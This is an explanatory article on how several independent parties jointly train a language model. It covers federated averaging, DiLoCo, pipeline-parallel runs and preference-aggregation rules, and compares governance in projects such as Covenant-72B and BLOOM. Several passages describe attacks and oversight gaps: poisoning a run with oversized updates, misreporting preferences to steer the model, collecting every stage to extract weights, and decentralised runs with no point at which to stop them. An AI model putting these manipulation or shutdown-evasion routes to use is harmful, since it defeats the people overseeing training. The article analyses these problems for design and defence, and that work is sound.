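# Alignment and oversight when many independent parties train one model

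## How many parties train one model

In multi-party training, several independent organisations or individuals train one AI model together. Each supplies data, computing power or feedback that the others see only in part. Some take part because they hold records that they are not allowed to move off their premises, others because they own only a few graphics cards and cannot afford a data centre. The model is usually a large language model, a program that continues text by predicting what comes next.

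Alignment means getting such a model to behave as the people responsible for it intend. Oversight means being able to inspect the model, correct it and, if necessary, stop it. Both are difficult even for a single company. In a shared run, the parties may also have different intentions, and perhaps no one has a full view of what went into the model. A participant is an independent party that contributes to the run. The coordinator is whoever sets the objective, combines the contributions and publishes the result.

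### Parameters, loss and gradient steps

A language model is a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training is the search for good values of these parameters, guided by the loss, which measures how bad the current values are. The usual loss for language is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the word that actually came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives a loss of 4.61.

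The gradient is a list with one entry per parameter. Each entry is the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. A gradient step moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The new parameters are w − η·g, where w is the current parameters, g is the gradient and η is the step size. Training repeats this many thousands of times on successive batches of text.

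A gradient step works the same way on any text. If the batch contains abusive text, the step makes abusive text more probable. The model's behaviour therefore depends on the choice of examples and loss, and in a shared run several parties may make that choice.

### One round of federated averaging

The standard method for sharing the work is federated averaging. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced it for training on data that stay on people's phones. One round goes as follows.

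1. The coordinator picks some participants and sends them the current parameters, w.
2. Each participant k takes a number of gradient steps on its own data and arrives at slightly different parameters, wₖ.
3. Each participant returns its update, which is the difference wₖ − w.
4. The coordinator combines the updates and adds the result to the old parameters:

w_new = w + Σ pₖ · updateₖ

Here pₖ is participant k's share of influence, and the shares add up to one. McMahan and colleagues wrote the last step as a weighted average of the returned models, Σ pₖ·wₖ. The two versions give the same answer because the shares add up to one, so the sum contains exactly one copy of w.

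Suppose three participants holding 600, 300 and 100 examples train a model together, and one of its parameters stands at 2.0. After local training, they propose changing it by +0.6, −0.3 and +1.0. McMahan and colleagues set each participant's share in proportion to its amount of data, so the shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. These shares determine how much each party's data count in the combined change, which is 0.36 − 0.09 + 0.10 = 0.37, making the new value 2.37. With equal shares, it would be 2.43. The parameter rises under either rule, although the second participant proposed lowering it.

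McMahan and colleagues warn that averaging separately trained models can produce an arbitrarily bad model. They tested this with two small networks for recognising handwritten digits, each trained on its own 600 images. The average was much worse than either network when the two started from different random parameters, but when they started from the same parameters, it had a considerably lower loss on the full set of images than the better of the two. This is why every round begins by sending everyone the same copy of the model. With this shared start, the method needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication than exchanging gradients at every step.

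### Hundreds of steps between exchanges

Large language models make communication expensive, since an update has as many entries as the model has parameters. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, kept the structure of federated averaging and stretched the local phase. Each group of machines, or "island", takes 500 steps alone before it reports. The coordinator averages the updates with equal shares and then applies the average with momentum, meaning that it carries over part of the direction of earlier rounds. Without the momentum, the method is ordinary federated averaging. (Engineers often record the update the other way round, as old parameters minus new, and subtract it. They call that quantity a pseudo-gradient.)

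With eight islands, DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 15.02 on held-out text. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about the next word, so lower is better. A conventional run with the same amount of computation, which exchanged gradients at every step, reached 15.30 and communicated 500 times as much. Going from 50 local steps to 1,000 raised perplexity by only 2.9%. The largest model in these experiments had only 400 million parameters, and later measurements are somewhat less favorable. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that going from one island to eight is equivalent to a 1.5-fold cut in training computation.

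Douillard and colleagues also sorted the text by topic, so that each island trained on different material, and the final quality was about the same as with a random split. This is encouraging for runs whose participants hold different data. But the experiment measured quality by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. It did not address the separate problem of participants who disagree about how a model should answer a question.

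The long local phase also makes oversight harder. At the batch size in the DiLoCo experiments, 500 local steps cover about 260 million tokens (words or pieces of words). The coordinator receives only the net change from those steps, as one number per parameter, without a record of the individual steps.

### Four kinds of contribution

How much the parties can see of one another's work depends on what they contribute.

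**An update from private data.** In the original federated case, the coordinator sees the update and the participant keeps the data. Some of the data can still leak through the update. McMahan and colleagues give the example of a simple model whose inputs are word counts, where the non-zero entries of the gradient reveal exactly which words the user typed. Sums of many gradients from a deep network are harder to decode, though attacks remain possible. The coordinator also cannot read the examples behind a strange update to find out whether they are rare, mislabelled or malicious. McMahan and colleagues note that averaging does not require knowing who sent an update, so participants could send theirs anonymously. This would help privacy, but the coordinator would have nobody to question about a harmful update.

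**An update from assigned data.** Here the coordinator hands out the text. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter run in which each participant trained for 30 steps on its assigned portion, then put its update in storage that all the others could read. The others can therefore inspect the data, the starting parameters and the update, but they cannot see whether the participant actually trained on the assigned text. They could check by repeating the work and comparing the results, but repeating all of it would take as much computation as the run itself.

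Either kind of update requires the participant to hold the whole model, which *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024) treats as infeasible for individuals without a large cluster. Pipeline parallelism removes this requirement by dividing the model among participants. A language model is a stack of layers, each of which transforms a list of numbers and passes it up to the next. In the method described in *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026), each participant holds one block of consecutive layers, called a stage, and communicates only with the stages next to it. A batch of text passes up through the stages as lists of numbers, then the gradient passes back down and each stage adjusts its own parameters.

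In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) used this method to train Pluralis-8B, an 8.6-billion-parameter model. They split the model into seven stages, with many copies of each, and trained it over 40 days on 330 contributed machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards. Each participant sees its own layers and the numbers that pass into and out of them, while its neighbours see only what comes out of those layers. Because a participant holds only one stage, it cannot run the whole model on its own machine, so it cannot independently test what it is helping to build.

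A patient attacker might get round this by leaving and rejoining under new names until it had collected every stage. Long and colleagues estimate the chance of success at about (pRT)^S, where p is the attacker's share of the machines, R the number of copies of each stage, T the number of time steps and S the number of stages. An attacker with one machine in a thousand, in a run with ten copies of each stage, would probably succeed after about a hundred time steps. To prevent this, they propose periodically transforming the parameters of neighbouring stages, one by a random matrix and the other by its inverse. The two changes cancel out, so the model behaves as before, but stages collected at different times no longer work together. In their tests, repairing a mismatched model by further training took at least 60% of the text needed to train one from scratch.

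This secrecy has a commercial purpose. If no participant can take a copy of the whole model, the group can charge for access and share the revenue. But the secrecy is incomplete, because services hosted by Pluralis Research, the company behind Agora, save checkpoints of the run, and anyone with a checkpoint of every stage has the whole model.

**Sampled answers.** In reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, the model attempts a question many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more probable. Producing the attempts is most of the work, and it is easy to give to outside parties. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) reports a run in which volunteers downloaded the current 32-billion-parameter model and generated answers. A formula based on the volunteer's address and the step number picked the questions, so nobody could choose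 easy ones. Validators, the parties that decide which contributions to use, checked the answers. Trusted central machines then computed the updates and sent out new parameters.

Of the four arrangements, this one gives the coordinator the clearest view, because an answer is text that a person can read. The volunteers also see the whole model, but they never write to its parameters directly. The coordinator can't see how a volunteer produced an answer. A volunteer might run a smaller model to save money or substitute its own text, so Jaghouar and colleagues required a fingerprint of the computation with every answer.

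### Distributed and decentralised training

The same techniques serve two different arrangements, and writers do not agree on what to call them. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) usefully distinguishes distributed training, which runs across several distant sites under one controlling body, from decentralised training, which runs on many owners' machines without such a body. *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) calls both arrangements decentralised and separates "organisational" from "community-driven" cases.

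*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing connections between data centres can roughly provide. The sites worked at their own pace, and in tests with deliberate failures, training continued when a whole group of machines dropped out. The run raises no new question about who is in charge, because one company chose the data and the objective and can switch the machines off.

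Pluralis-8B is a current example of decentralised training, at a scale still far below that of the leading models. It is only partly decentralised. Avraham and colleagues describe a single gatekeeping service, the Authorizer, that checks the software of every arriving machine and assigns the machine to a stage. According to Kryś and colleagues, training can remain centralised in two ways. One server may synchronise the model, or one organisation may direct and monitor the machines. In 2025 they found no training protocol that fully avoided both, though some developers were aiming to.

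Research is moving away from keeping every copy of the model identical. Pluralis Research's *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* replaces the global average with averages among a few machines at a time, so the copies never all match. An inspector would then have to decide which copy to test.

### Who may join

Training runs also differ in who can join, which affects what anyone can do after something goes wrong. At one end, the participants are a few known institutions that can sign agreements and hold one another to them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), for example, mentions a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the parameters, data and code.

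An approved list is looser, because the organiser vets each participant but the participants need no ties to one another. INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, was trained this way on up to 14 groups of machines. Its participants trained alone for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent 7 minutes synchronising, according to Epoch AI.

A permissionless run accepts anyone whose machine meets the technical conditions. Agora recorded 669 arrivals and 607 departures in 40 days. Expelling someone has little effect if that person can return under another name, and one person can also pose as many participants. The organisers know almost nothing about the participants, so they have to rely on checking the work itself.

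### Three questions for any shared run

Somebody sets the aims of training by choosing the loss, the data and the shares pₖ, and later the questions and scores for reinforcement learning. Participants may have agreed to these choices, or they may have joined a run in which a coordinator had already made them.

Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues (2021) observe in *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* that any single participant can jeopardise a whole run by sending incorrect updates, deliberately or by mistake. The averaging formula doesn't prevent this, because a participant with a one per cent share can move the model as far as it likes by making its update large enough, for example a hundred times too large.

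A coordinator that computes every update can stop training by stopping its own machines. Kryś and colleagues point out that a fully decentralised run may have no obvious point at which to intervene, and they know of no clear solution.

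## Choosing whose preferences the model learns

The shares pₖ in the averaging formula work like voting weights. A participant with a share of 0.6 has six times the influence of one with a share of 0.1, on every parameter and in every round. Federated averaging sets the shares by amount of data, and there is a good statistical reason for this. If all the examples come from one population and there is one right answer to learn, weighting by data comes closest to training on everything in one place. But when participants want different things from the model, this weighting also resolves their disagreement mostly in favour of whoever holds the most records.

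Suppose three participants with shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 disagree about how readily a medical assistant should refer its users to a doctor. Call this setting x, where 0 means almost never and 1 means every time. Their ideal values are 0, 0.2 and 1, and each participant's loss is the squared distance between x and its ideal. Training with data weights then minimises

0.6·x² + 0.3·(x − 0.2)² + 0.1·(x − 1)²

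The weighted average of the ideals minimises a sum like this, and here it is 0.06 + 0.10 = 0.16. With equal shares it would be 0.4. The coordinator could instead minimise the largest of the three losses, which puts x halfway between the two extreme ideals, at 0.5.

| Rule | Setting x | Loss of largest party | Loss of middle party | Loss of smallest party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data weights | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.71 |
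| Equal weights | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Smallest worst loss | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.25 |

Every row has the same participants with the same aims, so the rule alone explains why one model seldom refers anyone and another refers people half the time.

The rules also differ in how a participant can gain influence. When data stay private, the coordinator may have to rely on each participant to report how much it holds. If the smallest party claimed 1,000 examples instead of 100, data weighting would give 0.56 instead of 0.16. Equal weights remove the incentive to exaggerate but reward anyone who enrols twice. With two seats, the smallest party would move the result from 0.4 to 0.55. Minimising the worst loss is unaffected by either tactic, because extra examples or seats don't change who is worst off.

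### Feedback from groups that keep their data

The choice of rule is easiest to see in post-training, the later stages that shape how a model behaves. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge the model's answers by rating or comparing them. Normally one company collects all the judgments, but in the federated version each group keeps its own. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) describes one round of this process as follows.

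1. The model on the coordinator's server answers a batch of questions.
2. The server sends the questions and answers to every group.
3. Each group scores the answers using its own private preference data.
4. The groups send back their scores and nothing else.
5. The server combines the scores for each answer into a single number, the reward.
6. The server updates the model so that answers with a high reward become more probable, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started with.

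The groups never touch the parameters, so their whole influence on the model passes through step 5. If N groups give an answer the scores r₁ to r_N, the simplest ways of combining them are

average = (1/N) · Σ rᵢ

minimum = the lowest of the rᵢ

The average favours total satisfaction, so small gains for many groups can outweigh a large loss for one. The minimum favours the worst-served group and throws away what all the others reported. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, propose a family of rules that includes both:

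alpha aggregation = (1/α) · log[ (1/N) · Σ exp(α·rᵢ) ]

The number α adjusts the rule, which is defined as the plain average when α is zero. As α becomes very negative, the result approaches the minimum. As α becomes very positive, the result approaches the maximum, which favours the best-served group.

Suppose three groups give answer A scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and each gives answer B 0.55. B's combined score is 0.55 under every rule because the groups agree about it. A's is 0.60 under the average, which makes A the choice, and 0.10 under the minimum, which makes B the choice. With α at −1, A's is 0.53, so even this mild setting is enough to change the choice from A to B.

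All these rules assume that a score of 0.8 means the same thing from every group. If one group scored from 0 to 10 and the others from 0 to 1, it would have about ten times as much influence on the average. Rescaling every group's scores to the same range fixes this, but it also gives a group that hardly cares about a question the same range as one that cares a great deal.

### What experiments with these rules found

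Srewa and colleagues compared the average, minimum and maximum with an adaptive rule of their own. They used Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters, and 2,554 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys of world opinion. Each country was one group. The model had to estimate what share of people would choose each option in one task and rank the options in the other. The instructions referred to "a typical group" without naming a country, so the model had to find one compromise for all the countries.

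The adaptive rule gives more weight to groups that the model has served badly so far. It switches to a plain average whenever the groups' scores are nearly equal.

On the first task the rules hardly differed. With training based on the distance between the model's estimates and each country's target, the average, minimum and adaptive rules all ended with a mean distance of 0.05, and 0.06 for the worst-served country. The ranking task separated them more. On a scale from 0 to 1 that gives most credit for getting the top places right, the adaptive rule averaged 0.61 across countries, against 0.58 for the plain average and 0.53 for the minimum. For the worst-served country, however, the plain average did slightly better than the adaptive rule, by 0.47 to 0.45. (The text of the paper gives 0.61 as the adaptive rule's worst-country score, but the results table shows that figure as the average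 over all countries.)

In *APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, April 2026), the same researchers refined the adaptive rule and tested it more widely, using three models with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters and adding a second survey in which the groups are sections of the American public, such as Protestants, Republicans or people with high incomes. The rule keeps a running record of each group's satisfaction, and each update combines 80% of the old record with 20% of the latest scores. A group's weight is proportional to exp((1 − record)/0.1), so a group whose record is 0.1 lower than another's gets about 2.7 times as much weight.

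The headline result is an improvement of up to 28% over plain averaging for the worst-served group. This matches one case, where Gemma-2-2B ranked options from the world survey and the worst country's score rose from 0.359 with averaging to 0.461. The minimum rule reached 0.420. The original model scored 0.434 before this training, so training with the plain average lowered the worst-served country's score. On the other task with the same model and survey, the gain over averaging was much smaller (0.812 to 0.843).

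The results on American groups are mixed. When Gemma-2-2B ranked options, the worst group scored 0.315 with APPA, 0.312 with the minimum rule and 0.309 with the average rule. When the smallest model estimated shares, the average score across groups was higher with the minimum rule (0.823) than with APPA (0.780). Srewa and colleagues attribute this to the model's limited capacity.

These experiments show that the combining rule can matter a good deal to the worst-served group, but they are weaker evidence about which rule is best. For the same model and survey, plain averaging was slightly ahead for the worst-served country in the first study and far behind in the second. One likely reason is that the first version of the adaptive rule switched to plain averaging much sooner. Multiple-choice surveys are also an easy test, and Srewa and colleagues say this one may make agreement across groups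 easier than most material would.

The groups' preferences also came from a model. Each country had answered only some of the questions, so the researchers filled the gaps with a small predictor, described in *PluralLLM* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025), that estimates a group's remaining answers from a few known ones. Both studies used these estimates as the target in training and testing, so a high score means agreement with the predictor. Neither study asked people in those countries whether the finished model suited them. The groups trained the predictor together by federated averaging, which weighted each group by the size of its dataset. Even if the later stage counts every country equally, the scores it combines come from a predictor on which larger datasets had more influence.

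### When participants exaggerate

So far every participant has reported its aims honestly, but a participant can gain by exaggerating them. In the medical example, the smallest party wants x = 1 and gets 0.16. If it reports 9.4 instead, the weighted average becomes 0.06 + 0.94 = 1. With equal weights, it only needs to report 2.8. Minimising the worst loss does the most for the worst-off party, but in this example it is also the easiest rule to exploit, because a report of 2 is enough.

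The coordinator could refuse any report outside the range from 0 to 1. This stops the smallest party from exaggerating, because its ideal is already at the limit. But moderate parties also have a reason to exaggerate. The middle party, whose ideal is 0.2, can now report 0.33 and move the data-weighted result from 0.16 to 0.2.

Adaptive weights can be manipulated in a different way. Under APPA, a group that subtracted 0.2 from all its scores would still rank the answers in the same order, but it would appear badly served. Once its record reflected the lower scores, its weight relative to the other groups would be about seven times as large. The experiments included only honest groups, so they do not show how much damage this would do.

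A rule is strategyproof if no participant can ever do better by misreporting, whatever the others report. The ordinary median has this property on a single scale. The unweighted median of 0, 0.2 and 1 is 0.2, and it stays at 0.2 when the smallest party reports 9.4, because only the side on which a report falls matters. To move the median, that party would have to report a value below 0.2, which would take the result further from its ideal. Hervé Moulin, an economist, proved in 1980 that this works whenever each voter has one ideal point and likes a result less the further it lies from that point. (The same property makes the median useful against attackers, who are the subject of a later section.)

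The median has drawbacks too. It ignores how strongly the smallest party feels, and the three losses add up to 0.68, compared with 0.56 under equal weights. If the coordinator weights the median by data, the largest party has more than half the votes and gets its ideal of 0. With an even number of participants, one of them may also be able to gain by misreporting. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2021) point out in *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* that two voters at 0 and 1 would get the midpoint if both were honest, but the first can report −1 and get exactly 0. Moulin's remedy was to add a fictitious voter at a fixed position, and someone has to choose that position.

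### Why the median does not extend to a whole model

A model has billions of parameters, and even a short list of its behaviours has many dimensions. One way to extend the median to many dimensions is to take it separately in each one. No single participant can then gain by misreporting, though several acting together can. But the result may be something nobody wanted. Suppose three participants each want the whole training budget spent on their own language, so their ideals are (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1). In every dimension two of the three numbers are zero, so the median budget is (0,0,0).

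The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the reports. In the budget example it gives each language a third, which is a sensible compromise, and a minority of participants cannot move it wherever they like. But El-Mhamdi and colleagues proved that it is not even approximately strategyproof in general. For any factor, however large, some arrangement of voters lets a participant misreport and end up closer to its ideal by that factor. Such arrangements require the participant's ideal to lie in a very particular place, so large gains should be uncommon in practice.

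El-Mhamdi and colleagues show that when there are many voters and their reports follow a reasonably smooth distribution, there is a limit to how much a voter can gain by shifting their report. The limit is higher the more the voters are split along one dimension compared with the rest. They also warn of a vicious circle in which voters gain by shifting their reports towards the most divisive issue, which makes that issue even more dominant in the next round.

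A more sophisticated rule is unlikely to solve the median's problems. According to *Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location* (2020), in two dimensions the median taken dimension by dimension is the only rule that is strategyproof, treats all voters alike and never picks a point if another would be better for some voter and worse for none. Even this rule's result depends on the choice of axes. Participants in a training run care about the model's behaviour, and a single behaviour depends on many parameters at once, so these properties are not guaranteed for a median taken parameter by parameter.

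### What honest feedback costs

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when the people who compare answers are trying to steer the finished model. In the paper's mathematical model, each of k people has a reward function that is a weighted sum of known features of an answer, such as length or caution. The aim is to maximise their average reward.

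They first prove that one dishonest person can make an existing method's result almost arbitrarily bad. The liar claims a strong preference about a feature that nobody, including the liar, cares about, and this pulls the model away from what the others want. They also prove that any fully strategyproof method can, in the worst case, achieve no more than 1/k of the best possible average reward, where k is the number of participants.

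The second proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory. With three or more options and no restriction on what voters may want, a strategyproof rule must either always follow the same voter or only choose between two options fixed in advance. In a training run, the first possibility is the coordinator deciding everything. Participants would then have no reason to lie, because their stated preferences would not affect the result.

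To do better, Kleine Buening and colleagues require only approximate honesty. Their method uses each person's comparisons to estimate that person's feature weights, with a margin of error. It takes the median weight for each feature, then chooses the behaviour that does best under the most pessimistic values within those margins. The limit on what a person can gain by lying is proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per person, so four times as many comparisons halve it.

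The price appears in how far the result may fall short of the best average reward. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the limit is

√(d/k) + k·√(d/n)

The first term comes from using a median instead of an average, and only adding people can reduce it. Adding people also increases the second term unless each person supplies more comparisons. If the number of people doubles, each must supply four times as many comparisons to keep the second term from growing. The guarantee is therefore most useful for a run with thousands of volunteers who each supply many comparisons. A consortium of five institutions cannot reduce the first term by collecting more data.

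The method also assumes that the level of each feature can be set independently within its range. This rules out trade-offs, such as a more cautious model necessarily being less informative, but participants are most likely to argue about such trade-offs. The proofs cover only rewards that are weighted sums of known features, and Kleine Buening and colleagues leave other rewards to future work.

Two other methods encourage people to report honestly. Park and colleagues design charges that depend on what each person reports, so that telling the truth becomes the best strategy. Charges may suit paid labellers, but a hospital or a volunteer probably wouldn't agree to pay for giving an opinion. In *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, Hao and Duan (2026) instead give more influence to people whose past reports proved accurate, and prove that honesty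 is then the best strategy. Their examples are questions that sensors can settle afterwards, such as whether a road was congested, but sensors can't settle how cautious a medical assistant should be.

### No rule is neutral

A coordinator who pools everyone's comparisons and fits one reward to them, as standard training does, is still using a voting rule. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes how this method implicitly applies a Borda count when the data do not record whose preferences are whose. In a Borda count, each voter gives an option one point for every other option they rank below it.

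Suppose three participants rank three possible answers A, B, C, and two others rank them B, C, A. The Borda count, which gives two points for each first place and one for each second, gives A 6 points, B 7 and C 2, so B wins. Without C, A would have won by 3 to 2. Whoever chooses which answers to compare can therefore change the winner, even by adding an answer that has no chance of winning. Participants can also change the winner by misreporting their rankings. If two of A's supporters pretend to rank B last, B drops to 5 points and A wins.

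The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no rule for combining individual rankings into a collective one can always respect unanimous preferences, decide between two options without regard to a third, and avoid making one voter a dictator.

Arrow's theorem concerns rankings, and Park and colleagues avoid it by combining numerical scores. They justify alpha aggregation by six conditions from social choice theory, the study of collective decisions. One is that the groups' names should not matter, and another is that moving reward from a better-served group to a worse-served one should not lower the result. The latter condition rules out positive values of α, which favour the best-served groups. It allows zero and all negative values, which give rules ranging from the plain average almost to the minimum. The participants therefore still have to decide how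 much a large loss for one of them should count against small gains for the rest.

Keeping the software's default is also a choice. Publishing a run's shares, combining rule and method of selecting questions at least lets participants object to them before training begins.

### Letting each participant have its own model

One reply is that the participants need not agree, because a model can behave differently for each of them. Park and colleagues analyse two versions. In the first, everyone shares one description of answers, but each person has their own weights over it. In the second, people with similar preferences are grouped into clusters, with one model per cluster. More clusters fit their members better but leave less data for each, and each cluster's model still depends on the rule used to combine its members' preferences.

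*Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (Koo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested a version for participants who keep their data to themselves. Half the participants held only comparisons of which answer was more helpful, and the other half held only comparisons of which was less harmful. The method summarises each participant's preferences in a short list of numbers, which the shared model takes as an extra input. GPT-4o then judged the answers against those of a fixed baseline.

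With ten participants and a two-billion-parameter model, the personalised method won 73% of the comparisons on helpfulness and 96% on harmlessness, while a conventional single-preference method won 52% and 83%. With a hundred participants, each holding less data, the personalised method won 60% and 92%, and the conventional method 41% and 75%. The personalised method also worked almost as well for participants who had taken no part in training.

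Koo and colleagues also varied the share of participants who cared about helpfulness. When that share dropped from 80% to 20%, another single-preference method fell from 51% to 44% on helpfulness and rose from 70% to 78% on harmlessness. The personalised method changed by only about three points on each. Personalisation therefore makes a participant's results depend much less on how many others agree with it.

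Personalisation works less well for rules that protect people outside the run. Koo and colleagues warn that extreme personalisation could reinforce users' harmful biases, and say that any deployment must balance it with robust safety guardrails. If a participant's data favour answering every request, faithful personalisation would give that participant a model that answers dangerous ones. If the model's parameters are published, anyone who downloads them may be able to supply any list of preferences. Each participant in the medical example could have its own value of x, but a ban on explaining how to poison someone has to apply to all of them, and they still have to decide together what it covers.

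## Dividing the decisions in a training consortium

A combining rule sets how much each participant's contribution counts, but other decisions also determine how the model behaves. Someone chooses the training data, sets the objective, admits participants, scores their contributions, carries out the post-training, releases the model, changes the rules, and sets the terms for leaving. A project can let anyone take part in one of these eight decisions while a single group makes the other seven.

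Five projects divided these decisions in very different ways. Covenant-72B and INTELLECT-1 pooled computing power over the internet. More than a thousand volunteer researchers planned BLOOM, a multilingual model, and trained it on a French supercomputer in 2022. In MELLODDY, ten pharmaceutical companies trained on their confidential data between 2019 and 2022. FlexOlmo is a 2025 design from Ai2, a non-profit research institute, for data owners who want to be able to withdraw their contribution.

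| Decision | Covenant-72B | INTELLECT-1 | BLOOM | MELLODDY | FlexOlmo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Organisers | Organisers | Working groups | Each company, for itself | Ai2 for the public part, each owner for its own |
| Objective | Organisers | Organisers | Working groups | Shared design, private tasks | Ai2 |
| Admission | Anyone with the hardware | Organisers' approved list | Open to volunteers | Agreement among the companies | Whoever assembles the model |
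| Scoring | Validator | Organisers, by vetting beforehand | Working groups | Each company, on its own tests | Whoever assembles the model |
| Post-training | Organisers | Organisers and a partner company | A group of members | Each company, for itself | Whoever assembles the model |
| Release | Organisers, open licence | Organisers, open licence | The project, licence with forbidden uses | Each company keeps its own model | Ai2 |
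| Changes of rule | Organisers, and the network beneath them | Organisers | Working groups and their chairs | The companies jointly | Ai2 |
| Exit | Free, but past updates stay in | Free, but past updates stay in | Free, but past work stays in | Past updates stay in the shared part | The owner's part comes out |

Covenant-72B had the most open admission of the five, and its participants had among the least say in everything else.

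### What the participants in Covenant-72B decided

The company Covenant AI published the model in March 2026. Its pre-training, the long first stage of training on ordinary text, was the largest such run that independent participants had carried out over the internet. Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 participants during the run. Participants could join without approval, but each was expected to bring at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, so in practice the run was open to anyone with access to a data-centre server.

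The organisers chose and prepared all the training text in advance. Participants could not add or remove any, for example to include more Swahili or fewer web forums. About 1.09 trillion tokens came from a public collection of web pages. The last 14 billion came from a mixture of roughly 27% instructions, 20% synthetic web text, 15% code and 13% mathematics. The rest was ordinary web text, included so that the model would not forget what it had learned.

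A validator then chose which updates to use, scoring them mainly by how much they reduced the loss on small samples of text. It accepted at most 20 per round. On average, 24.4 participants submitted an update and 16.9 of those updates were used. The run weighted the chosen updates equally and scaled their sizes so that none could dominate.

The organisers also adjusted the training during the run. When fewer participants joined than planned, they held the learning rate (the size of the local steps) constant for 13,500 steps to extend the schedule. When progress stalled near the end, they cut the size of the step taken on each combined update from 1 to 0.65.

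Finally, they fine-tuned the model outside the network on 14.8 billion tokens of conversations, code, mathematics and similar material, about 1.3% as many as in pre-training. This stage turned a program that continues text into one that answers people, and questions like the medical assistant's referrals would usually come up here. The participants, who had supplied nearly all the computation by then, had no part in the fine-tuning.

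There are two reasonable arguments for this arrangement. Participants who cannot choose the text have one less way to poison the model. Covenant AI also released the parameters from before and after fine-tuning under a permissive licence, so anyone who dislikes the chat model can fine-tune the earlier version to behave differently, using about a hundredth of the original computation. That is still a lot of computation for a volunteer, though, and most people use the version of a model that its publisher offers.

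The run showed that strangers can train a competent model together. Before fine-tuning, Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. Two models trained in conventional data centres scored slightly lower: Meta's LLaMA-2-70B scored 65.6%, and the openly documented K2, with 65 billion parameters, scored 65.5%. Covenant-72B did worse than both on HellaSwag, a test of everyday situations, scoring 80.6% against LLaMA-2-70B's 84.3% and K2's 82.9%. Exchanging updates took only about 70 seconds after every 20 minutes of training.

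The chat model scored 64.7% on a test of following instructions, compared with 45.5% for K2's chat version and 40.7% for LLaMA-2's. On school mathematics problems it scored 63.9%, compared with K2's 79.0%. Lidin and colleagues caution that the comparisons are not fully controlled, since the models had different data and training recipes. LLaMA-2 also dates from 2023, so a model that matches it is still far behind the leading models of 2026. The thirteen benchmarks for the chat model cover knowledge, reasoning and following instructions, but none tests whether it refuses dangerous requests or how it handles questions on which people disagree.

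Having a list of approved participants doesn't automatically give them more influence. With or without a list, they get a say only if the organisers grant them one. INTELLECT-1 and Psyche Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter run, both used approved lists. In INTELLECT-1, the company Prime Intellect chose the data and did the post-training with another company, Arcee AI.

### The break with Bittensor

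Covenant AI controlled its run but depended on Bittensor, a network it didn't control. Bittensor is a blockchain, a public ledger kept by many computers, with its own currency, TAO. The former Google engineer Jacob Steeves co-founded it in 2019, and it had a market value of $2.7 billion by December 2025, according to Fortune (2025). The network is divided into subnets, each with an owner, a task and a token. It issues new TAO to the subnets, and these "emissions" pay the people who do the work. Covenant-72B ran on Subnet 3. Steeves also co-wrote the 2025 paper that introduced the project's scoring method.

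On 9 April 2026 Covenant AI left. Its founder, Sam Dare, wrote that Bittensor's promise that no single entity controls it "is a lie". As The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports, three people jointly held the keys for upgrading the network, a group known as the triumvirate, and Dare alleged that Steeves effectively controlled all three and made changes whenever he liked. Dare also accused him of four specific acts against Covenant:

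- suspending emissions to its subnets
- taking away its power to moderate its own community channels
- declaring its infrastructure obsolete without consulting it
- selling large amounts of its tokens, visibly, at moments of conflict.

Steeves answered the next day that he could not suspend emissions, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). He said he had sold some of his tokens in Covenant's three subnets because the subnets were not running, and that this had affected emissions as any holder's sale does. The sales were less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He said that Dare had closed his own channels, but acknowledged temporarily stopping Dare from deleting posts there that Steeves described as honest criticism. He said he did not know what the charge about infrastructure meant, and he did not respond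 to the charge that he controlled the triumvirate.

The two accounts agree on more than their tone suggests. Both men say that Steeves sold tokens, and Steeves accepts that the sales affected Covenant's emissions and that he could restrict what Dare did in his own channel. They disagree about the size and purpose of the sales. But when a subnet's income depends on its token's price, a big investor can reduce that income by selling, without any special privilege.

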